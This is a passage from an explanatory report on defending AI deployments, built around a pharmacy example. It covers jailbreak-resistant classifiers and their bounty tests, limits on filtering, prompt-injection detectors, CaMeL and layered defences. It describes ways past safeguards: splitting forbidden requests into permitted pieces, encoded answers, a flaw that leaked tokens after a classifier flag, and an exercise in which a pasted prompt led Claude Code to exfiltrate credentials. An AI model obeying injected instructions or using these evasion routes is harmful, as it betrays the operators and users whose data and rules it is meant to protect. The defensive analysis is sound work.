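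The formula gives 9.5% for the same p and k. The measured figure could be lower for several reasons, one of which is rounding. If the true single-try rate were 0.06%, independent tries would give 5.8%.

Some targets are also much weaker than others. Suppose one target in 20 can be broken on 2% of tries and the other 19 can't be broken at all. The average single-try rate is still 0.1%, but after 100 tries at each target the attacker has broken only 4.3% of them, because most of the targets can't be broken.

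Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from each failure should do better on the hundredth try than on the first. Because there are effects in both directions, the formula is only a rough guide, and an operator who wants to know how a classifier holds up over 100 tries has to test it by having someone make that many.

### Classifiers trained to resist jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, gives some of the best public evidence that a classifier can withstand attempts to get past it. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. It might permit recipes for mustard, for example, and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden prompts and answers. The researchers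 translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, and use it to train two classifiers.

One classifier reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the model mid-answer.

Sharma and colleagues built two versions of their classifiers, whose results are sometimes confused in citations. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype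 also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

The second version, which covered only chemical weapons and used thresholds that customers could accept, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, which a pharmacy's customers often ask. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

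The prototype went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak. The second version adds little overhead, but the paper reports only automated tests of it. The public test week, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on questions about chemical weapons, is better evidence of how a usable system holds up against people.

One report in the bounty programme at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had flagged the harmful answers correctly. A mistake in how the surrounding system enforced the flag let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after it. The pharmacy could make the same mistake at its gateway, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal it.

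Many of the best-scoring reports didn't really defeat the classifiers. Participants had found that they could get high scores from the automatic grader with very long answers, for example, and Sharma and colleagues believe that much of this text was far less useful than what an unguarded model would produce. Their observation that attackers target the weakest component also applies to the test, where participants exploited the grader.

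### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on the old design. It found that the main weakness was using one classifier to check only the prompt and another to check only the answer. An answer in an agreed code may look harmless to a classifier that never sees the prompt, and a prompt's purpose can stay hidden until the model starts to answer.

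Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed about 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce the computation, they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier reads everything and passes only the exchanges it flags, about a tenth of the traffic, to the large one. Because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal, many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable.

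In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers for each token and normally discards them. The probe combines these numbers into a score z using a weighted sum, like the last step of the classifiers that Kezins and colleagues tried to verify. Since the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

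Training the probe raises the problem of the unfinished sentence. The training data label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the first half of a harmful answer may be entirely innocent. If training treated every token alike, it would push the probe to sound the alarm during innocent openings. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens at a time and give position t in the text the weight

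w_t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

If one position scores −3 and another scores 3, the first gets 0.2% of the weight and the second gets 99.8%. An innocent opening in a harmful exchange then hardly counts, so the probe can score it as harmless without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

On live traffic the probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

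final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty programme for each stage of the work. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computation, relative to the old design | Refusals on real traffic |
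|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 version added 23.7%.

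The final system refuses about a third less real traffic than the old design. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the old design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for this comparison. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final system. All these rates are very low. At 0.05%, the pharmacy would refuse about 500 of its million daily messages, whereas its own classifier wrongly blocks 9,990. The comparison favours Anthropic's system, though, because few people ask about anything close to nerve agents, while the pharmacy's customers talk about self-harm and drugs every day.

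The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but thin. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks. If each discovery is independent, there is about a 12% chance that the old design would have produced one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the target questions and the bounty along the way. Participants spent less than half as many hours on the final system as the public spent on the 2025 system in the week they broke it.

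No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the design that runs a small classifier and then a large one. According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme turns up no universal jailbreak, the result therefore shows only what its participants could do for the money offered.

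A separate service can't provide this protection, because the probe reads the model's internal numbers, and only whoever runs the model has access to them. The pharmacy's gateway receives only text. The pharmacy could instead use a provider that builds a probe into its serving system, or run an open model itself and train its own probe.

### How much expert effort it takes

Anthropic tested its own product, so outside measurements are valuable. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

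The institute compares two leading systems, released six months apart and tested on requests for help with biological weapons, and finds that the later one took much more work to get past. For the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a published attack. For the later one, the experts had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

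Seven hours is a working day, so getting past the safeguards is difficult but possible. The first person to break a system has to do all the work, but the ten-minute result shows that once an attack is published, others can copy it with very little effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

The pharmacy's own categories may not have the same protection. The institute found that other harmful requests were often much easier to get answered than biological ones, even on the same system. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some recent systems. Developers have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, and the institute suggests that a subject with few innocent uses may be easier to block. Advice about medicines may be harder to block because it has many innocent uses.

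More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capability can also make a separate classifier less effective, because the model may understand a language or a code that the smaller classifier doesn't. For example, a current language model can converse in many more languages than the eight that Microsoft's text classifier covers.

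Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure of how well classifiers hold up. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for jailbreaks, the difficulty of finding one depends on how many attempts the program needs and whether anyone stops it from making them.

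### Limits that better training can't remove

All of this evidence concerns particular classifiers, and a better one might do better. Two theoretical papers ask whether any filter could be perfect.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that "semantic censorship", in which a filter judges text by its meaning, can be undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. This is because a model can follow instructions and carry out procedures like a computer program, so it can transform a forbidden answer into a form whose meaning the filter would have to work out. They also argue that a knowledgeable person can get a forbidden answer without disguising it, by asking for several permitted pieces and combining them afterwards. A filter that judges each message separately would allow every piece.

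The first argument uses undecidability to rule out a filter that is right about every possible text. The pharmacy does not need to meet such a strict standard, because it limits the length of messages and already accepts some errors. The second argument is more practical. A customer could ask some questions in the web chat and others in the mobile app, and only someone who could connect the two conversations would see the pattern.

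*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptography to reach a similar conclusion for filters on both prompts and outputs. Cryptographers assume that certain problems would take any computer impossibly long to solve without the key, and online banking depends on the same kind of assumption. If this assumption holds, there can be harmful text that a model can act on but that no filter with realistic resources can tell from harmless text. The result applies to filters with "black-box access", meaning access only to the model's inputs and outputs. The paper concludes that developers can't make a model safe by keeping its intelligence in one component and its judgment in another.

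The pharmacy's gateway is such a filter, as is every other classifier that runs as a separate service and reads only text. But the theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't give the pharmacy a miss rate or an estimate of how many hours an attacker would need, and a customer who rewords a question a few times isn't using cryptography. Still, the pharmacy can't expect a future version of the classifier to catch every attack.

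The theorem assumes black-box access, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal state. Reading that state may be partly why the probe catches attacks that a separate classifier misses. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make the probe secure, though, and Cunningham and colleagues offer test results but no proof that it is.

### What a higher cost achieves

The usual argument for using filters, even if every one can be broken, is that most security works by making attacks take more effort or resources, and a jailbreak can require these in several ways.

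Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with a long series of steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If each of ten necessary steps had an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers call their own, slightly more elaborate version of this calculation illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty and a partial answer can still help. The argument is also less reassuring for the pharmacy than for Anthropic, because a customer who wants to abuse a particular medicine may need only one answer.

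Disguising a request can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two kinds of jailbreak. It got 74.2% right when asked normally, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under the other, not much better than the 25% it would get by guessing among four options. But the large difference between the two jailbreaks worries the researchers, who expect attackers to find others that reduce accuracy less.

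The AI Security Institute argues that good safeguards on the most capable systems also create a delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", between when defenders know about a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

An operator can also limit how many tries an attacker gets. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes warnings and account terminations for repeated violations, defences against fraudulent new accounts, and monitoring for patterns across many conversations. Suppose the pharmacy suspends a customer after three blocked messages. An attacker whose tries each have a 10% chance of success then has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9^3) of getting through before the suspension, compared with 65% over ten tries. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance is 0.3%,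 compared with 9.5% over 100 tries.

This would also affect some innocent customers. With a false-block rate of 1% and independent errors, about one customer in 1,000 would reach three blocks within 20 messages. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because a carer who regularly asks about needles and morphine could be blocked week after week. The pharmacy should therefore have a person look at an account before suspending it.

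The pharmacy would also have to count blocks across all its programs, or a user suspended from the web chat could move to the app. A gateway is a good place to keep that count if the applications identify which customer sent each message. A suspended attacker can still open a new account. At three tries per account, 100 tries take 34 accounts. Opening that many is a nuisance if the pharmacy checks identities, but trivial if it accepts any email address.

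The last way to limit an attacker's search is to change the classifier while the search is under way. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public week, so participants could keep working on the same target. It says that in normal operation it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers to fix any weakness it found. With a constitution, this can be quick, because the developer adds the new case to the constitution and generates new training data. The participants also had a grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who obtained a real weapon recipe would have to try it to find out. An attacker who wants a screenshot of the web chat producing an insulting message can judge the result immediately.

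Operators can retrain a classifier against an attack only if they notice it. The classifier doesn't flag a successful jailbreak, so the operator's best evidence is usually the blocked attempts that came before it. Someone who copies a working attack from the internet doesn't leave any blocked attempts. If the pharmacy uses a classifier that anyone can download, an attacker can also test as many attempts as they like on their own copy, then send the pharmacy only the one that worked.

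## Prompt injection and the limits of inspecting text

If a customer gets a pharmacy's web chat to explain how to abuse a medicine, the answer breaks the pharmacy's rules no matter who reads it, so a good enough classifier could recognise it. An injected instruction, by contrast, may be harmless in itself. It becomes an attack because the model follows instructions from someone who has no right to give them.

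### The same sentence from two people

The sentence "send the customer list to this address" is a legitimate instruction when a branch manager types it to the ordering agent, perhaps because the pharmacy has hired a new delivery company. When the agent reads the same sentence on a supplier's web page, it is an attempt to steal customers' data. The difference is that only the manager has the authority to give the agent orders.

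A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give it the same score both times. Suppose the pharmacy tests it on many such sentences, each sent once by the manager and once planted in a web page. The false-block rate f and the miss rate m are then tied together:

f = 1 − m

When an attacker plants sentences worded exactly like a manager's, a classifier that reads only the text and catches 90% of the planted ones also blocks 90% of the manager's. Changing the threshold or using a better classifier on the same text doesn't help. The classifier needs each sentence's source as an input to distinguish them.

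*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a preprint from July, tested how much it helps to know where an instruction came from. It used two versions of each of 123 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work for agents. The action and the instruction were identical in both versions, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. When also given the sources, a language model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and scored both versions equally in the rest, while one with half a billion scored them equally in every pair.

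A capable enough model can therefore use information about authority. But Ray labelled every source correctly, and nobody was trying to disguise a source, whereas the pharmacy's gateway may not receive any labels.

### A content classifier tested on injections

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content. On a curated set of 60 agent actions, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. On AgentDojo, it flagged only 54% of the injections and wrongly blocked 10% of the acceptable requests.

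The AgentDojo test gave Llama Guard 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals as short instructions, without the emails or web pages that would have carried the attacks. Llama Guard could therefore judge only whether the requested act looked harmful, and about half of the attackers' goals did. With only 35 examples, the true share could plausibly be from 38% to 70%. The curated set was also small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

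Ray concludes that categories of harmful content apply only partly to what an agent is allowed to do. If the pharmacy relied on such a classifier to protect its ordering agent, the classifier would probably catch injected instructions to do something alarming but miss those to send an ordinary-looking email.

### Detectors built for injection

Some developers train classifiers to find injected instructions. An operator can put one between an agent and its tools to drop any tool output that looks like an attack. This is easy to add because neither the agent nor the model has to change.

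*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of these detectors on three benchmarks: BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench. BIPIA contains instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, Liu ran each task's correct tool calls without a language model to produce outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that changed as injected.

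The table shows five of the detectors. For the three detection columns, Liu set each threshold so that the detector blocked 1% of the harmless inputs in that benchmark.

| Detector | Caught on BIPIA | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
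| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A team that chose a classifier by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses almost every attack on AgentDojo. Its false alarms are just as bad. When a banking tool returned the message "Password updated.", PIGuard gave it the maximum score of 1.00, which would have stopped a harmless task.

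Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA and 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but those 53 appeared as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing new ones, so having seen an attack before did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks without having trained on either, probably because its training examples were also tool outputs with planted instructions.

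The detectors did worst on instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, but the next best detector caught 39% and the rest 20% or less. As in the customer-list example, such an instruction is wrong only because of who gave it.

Liu calls these detection rates upper bounds, because all the attacks were fixed in advance and an adaptive attacker would evade detection more often. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless data used for the test, which a real operator couldn't do. A 1% false-block rate is high for an agent. If the pharmacy's ordering agent reads twenty tool outputs for one order and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless orders will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^20).

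False alarms can be much more common on text that merely resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are right, and its maximum is 1. The same detector blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, taken from public collections. None of the three detectors they trained could, at any threshold, keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while blocking at most 10% of these prompts.

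Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar artificial prompts, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose difficult examples on purpose, so the figure of a third is not an estimate for everyday traffic. The pharmacy would still have some text like these examples, such as a supplier's notice telling buyers to disregard last month's price list.

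The same product can perform well on one test and badly on another. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, reports that Prompt Guard 2 missed between 95% and 100% of direct injections (those in the prompt itself) across eight subject areas, while raising almost no false alarms. Liu's better result for Prompt Guard 2 doesn't contradict this, because it comes from different inputs and a threshold that allowed more false alarms.

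Web pages are especially relevant to the ordering agent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test with 38,675 pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without. Most of the pairs use injections found on real websites. The best general-purpose model used as a detector wrongly flagged about 14–15% of the harmless pages. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%, depending on the page's format.

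Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while doing a task. The pharmacy therefore can't assume that a model good at detecting injections will be safe as an agent. In the same study, an automated attacker revised each failed injection according to how the agent responded, and the revised injections succeeded 78.79% of the time on average.

An operator can also have a judge inspect the agent's proposed actions instead of the text it reads. Ray tried this with a small agent on 949 AgentDojo runs. Without a judge, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict judge reduced that to 4, but it blocked 78% of all actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of actions and let 30 attacks succeed, but this reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

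Blocking an action can even lead to an attack. In a second comparison of 389 runs with and without the strict judge, 5 attacks succeeded only when the judge was present. After being blocked, the agent had tried something else, which led to a different attack. A test on recorded actions would not have revealed this, because it can't show how an agent reacts to being blocked.

### An attack that came through the user

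Even correct information about the source of an instruction may not stop an attack. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine work but included steps to collect login credentials and send them outside the company. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

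Anthropic's defences in the model rely on what the user wants, and in this case the user had supplied the instruction. The user was an employee who had the authority to instruct Claude but had unknowingly passed on someone else's instruction. Anthropic concluded that there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch". Labelling the prompt as the user's would have been accurate and would have made it look safer.

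The exercise repeated one prompt 25 times, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic also doesn't report testing a range of classifiers on it. A monitor that blocked sending credentials to any outside address, no matter who asked, might have stopped the theft. It would be enforcing a rule about what may leave the company and wouldn't need to recognise an attack.

Anthropic recommends enforcing such rules in the agent's environment. Regardless of anyone's intentions, egress control would have blocked the transfer, and limits on which files the agent could open would have kept it from reading the credentials.

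After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read those messages. The team added a marker to the discussion so they could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection looks similar to an older problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If the pharmacy's website inserted text from its search box directly into a query, an attacker could type part of a command and the database would run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

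In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, explains that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. A developer can mark part of a prompt as data, or train the model to give instructions priority, but nothing in the model enforces that boundary. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

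David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program. If they can't fix it in a language model, they have to limit the harm the model can do when somebody confuses it, and avoid using one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

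This argument rests on how current models work, and David C says only that there is a good chance the problem will persist. Better training could make injections rarer, but the advice holds as long as some succeed, and every detector above missed some in at least one test. David C doesn't reject detection or monitoring, and points out that failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attempt. David C warns about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and about filters for known bad phrases, which have the same weakness as a list of banned words.

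### Limiting what an agent can do

The pharmacy can reduce the damage from an injection it fails to recognise by giving each program only the permissions its job requires, which is called the principle of least privilege. The ordering agent needs suppliers' catalogues, stock levels and a way to place orders. If it has no access to the customer list, no instruction on a web page can make it send that list to anyone.

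David C cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The ordering agent could then do only what the pharmacy would let a supplier do while it was reading that supplier's page. The rule is easy to apply to a program that only summarises pages. But the pharmacy wouldn't let a supplier place orders on its behalf, so the agent would have to stop ordering as soon as it opened a catalogue.

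Egress control limits where stolen data can go, but data can still leave through permitted channels, as the upload through an approved address in Claude Cowork showed. Email is a common channel of this kind. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send data out in a plausible message.

A person can also confirm actions with serious consequences, such as paying a new supplier. This works only if the person is attentive. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and that they gave each request less attention as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably fine.

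Anthropic addressed this by having its agent ask for approval less often. It confined the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area where it could work freely but had no network access by default, and the number of requests fell by 84%. The pharmacy could similarly accept routine orders automatically and ask a manager only about new recipients or unusually large amounts. Each request should show the actual address and amount, because an injection could influence the agent's summary.

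Some tasks allow a tighter restriction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a separate model reads each document and can return only a simple answer, such as yes or no. If the pharmacy's batch job sorted customers' messages this way, a malicious message could cause the job to put it in the wrong category but couldn't change how the job handled anyone else's. However, the pharmacists would lose the written summaries and receive only counts and categories.

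### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL is a more flexible design, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two language models, one that plans the work and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a manager asks the ordering agent to buy 200 packs of the cheapest paracetamol in a catalogue and email the receipt to head office. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

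1. A planner, the model with access to tools, reads the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the catalogue, finds the cheapest paracetamol, orders 200 packs and emails the receipt.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, starts running the program and fetches the catalogue.
3. A quarantined model reads the catalogue and returns a product number. It has no tools, so it can't order or send anything.
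4. The interpreter stores the product number in a variable, with a label recording where it came from. Anything the program computes from that variable inherits the label. The planner's program can use the variable, but the planner never sees its value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the pharmacy's policies. One policy might forbid sending customer data to an address that came from a web page.

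If the catalogue contains the sentence about the customer list, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return the wrong text in place of a product number. The program has no step that opens the customer list, and the sentence can't make the planner add one because the planner never reads it. The interpreter thus restores, outside the model, roughly the separation that parameterised queries provide in a database.

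The labels matter when a program handles private data for a legitimate reason. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that uses private notes to answer an email. An instruction in the email can't add a step, but the program already has a step that sends a reply. Without labels, the quarantined model can copy the notes into that reply, and the program sends them. Labels mark the whole reply as private because one of its sources was private, so the interpreter blocks it. The interpreter would also block a reply that revealed nothing private, since the label depends only on the reply's sources.

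### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing each of 16 tasks with each of 9 injections. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the planner would have no reason to include, so separating the two models should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the planned program could already do what the attacker wanted. For example, a program that pays a bill has a payment step that an attacker might redirect.

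With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only about half as many tasks as with the checks off. Without the checks, some injections succeeded. Garby and colleagues built a system that completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Its planner can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable, but only before the agent reads any of the data.

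Separating the models is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen, because it normally decides each click from what it has just seen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program in advance with branches for everything that might appear. These programs averaged about 40 branches, against about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

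According to Foerster and colleagues, the separation guarantees that the planner decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Untrusted text can still influence the details of those actions and which branch the program takes. In their tests, a misleading element on a web page could steer the agent down a branch that the planner had written for another purpose.

A dishonest supplier could win the pharmacy's order by listing a false price. The same lie might fool a human buyer. The labels would show that the price came from the supplier, but the pharmacy can't forbid the agent from using suppliers' prices. It could limit the loss by capping the order value or comparing the price with last month's.

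A user can also tell an agent to do what a document says. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' system, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, which its designers consider outside CaMeL's scope. The other was a hotel review that the agent quoted word for word, which the benchmark counted as an attack.

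In another task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out any tool instructions in the file, which defeated the separation when the policy checks were off. A manager at the pharmacy would create the same problem by telling the ordering agent to "do what the supplier's email says".

The labels can miss some leaks. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. For example, if it changes the variable only when a customer's balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only when the program changes it, so the unchanged value can be sent out without a label. This flaw in the guarantee was found by analysing the design. Garby and colleagues avoid it in their own system with rules that they prove correct.

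To get CaMeL's separation, the pharmacy would need the agent's developers to build the planner, the interpreter and the labels into the agent itself, and the security team to write policies for the agent's tools. Adding another filter to the gateway wouldn't provide that separation. The pharmacy would still need a content classifier, because CaMeL controls where data goes but doesn't check whether an answer encourages self-harm.

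CaMeL does not solve the problem in Anthropic's exercise either. If a manager pasted an attacker's prompt into the ordering agent, the planner would treat it as the manager's own request and write a program to carry it out. A policy that let managers choose any recipient would allow the program to send customer data to the attacker. To prevent this, the pharmacy would need a rule that applied to managers too, such as a fixed list of addresses that can receive customer data.

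## Defence in depth: when layers add protection

The pharmacy's classifier misses some messages, egress control doesn't distinguish good medical advice from bad, and CaMeL doesn't help when a manager pastes in an attacker's prompt. Organisations usually respond to such gaps by combining several controls and calling the result defence in depth. The term means arranging safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm, so several filters qualify only if something else still works when one of them fails.

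### From reactors to language models

The phrase comes from military strategy, and nuclear engineers have given it an unusually exact meaning. In *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), often called INSAG-10, a group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels of protection:

1. prevent abnormal operation and equipment failures
2. detect failures and bring the plant back under control
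3. control the accidents that the designers planned for
4. control severe accidents and keep them from getting worse
5. limit the harm to people if radioactive material escapes

Each level does a different job and deals with what happens if the earlier ones fail. An evacuation plan, for example, doesn't depend on the reactor's cooling system. The pharmacy might start with a model trained to refuse, then add a classifier, limits on the data the ordering agent can read, a cap on its spending, and a procedure for cancelling bad orders and warning customers.

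*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents, calling for multiple independent controls at different layers, each covering the others' failure modes. Its minimum for a production agent includes a safety-trained model, filters on tool output, sandboxed tools, full logs and human review of irreversible actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that such layers complement each other, so one can't replace another.

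Redundancy is a narrower idea than defence in depth. If the pharmacy runs its classifier on two servers, customers still get answers when one server crashes, but both copies miss the same messages. Using many products doesn't amount to defence in depth either. A message in Polish may get through six filters if none of them works well in Polish.

### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose the pharmacy puts three classifiers in a row, any of which can block a message. Each misses 10% of violating messages and wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable ones. If their errors are independent, a violating message gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. An acceptable message passes all three with probability 0.98³, or 94.1%, so the pharmacy now wrongly blocks 5.9% of acceptable messages.

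A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. It might be a language that none of the classifiers handles well, a slang term newer than their training data, or an outage during which they all fail open. If β is the share of each layer's misses that come from such a cause, m is the miss rate and n is the number of layers, then

share of violations that get past every layer ≈ βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

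If a fifth of the misses are shared, the combined miss rate is 2% from shared misses plus 0.05% from the rest, or about 2%, which is twenty times the rate for independent layers. A fourth classifier with the same weakness would remove most of the 0.05% but none of the 2%. Halving the shared misses would lower the total to about 1.1%.

| Arrangement | Violating messages that get through | Acceptable messages blocked |
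|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% | 2% |
| Any of three can block, independent errors | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Any of three can block, a fifth of all errors shared | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Any of three can block, identical errors | 10% | 2% |
| Two of three must agree, independent errors | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Shared errors let more violations through, but they also reduce false blocks, because the classifiers reject many of the same acceptable messages. The last row uses a different rule, under which the system blocks a message only if at least two classifiers flag it. For a pharmacy with 999,000 acceptable messages a day, that would reduce false blocks from about 58,700 to 1,200, but the system would miss 28 of every 1,000 violations instead of one.

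None of these figures can be calculated from the classifiers' separate error rates alone. Ray gives the limits that hold however much the classifiers' errors overlap. When any layer can block, the share of violations that all the layers miss can't exceed the lowest single miss rate, here 10%. The combined false-block rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, here 2% to 6%. A buyer who has only the vendors' separate test results can't tell whether the three classifiers together miss 0.1% or 10%.

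### Separate builders, similar mistakes

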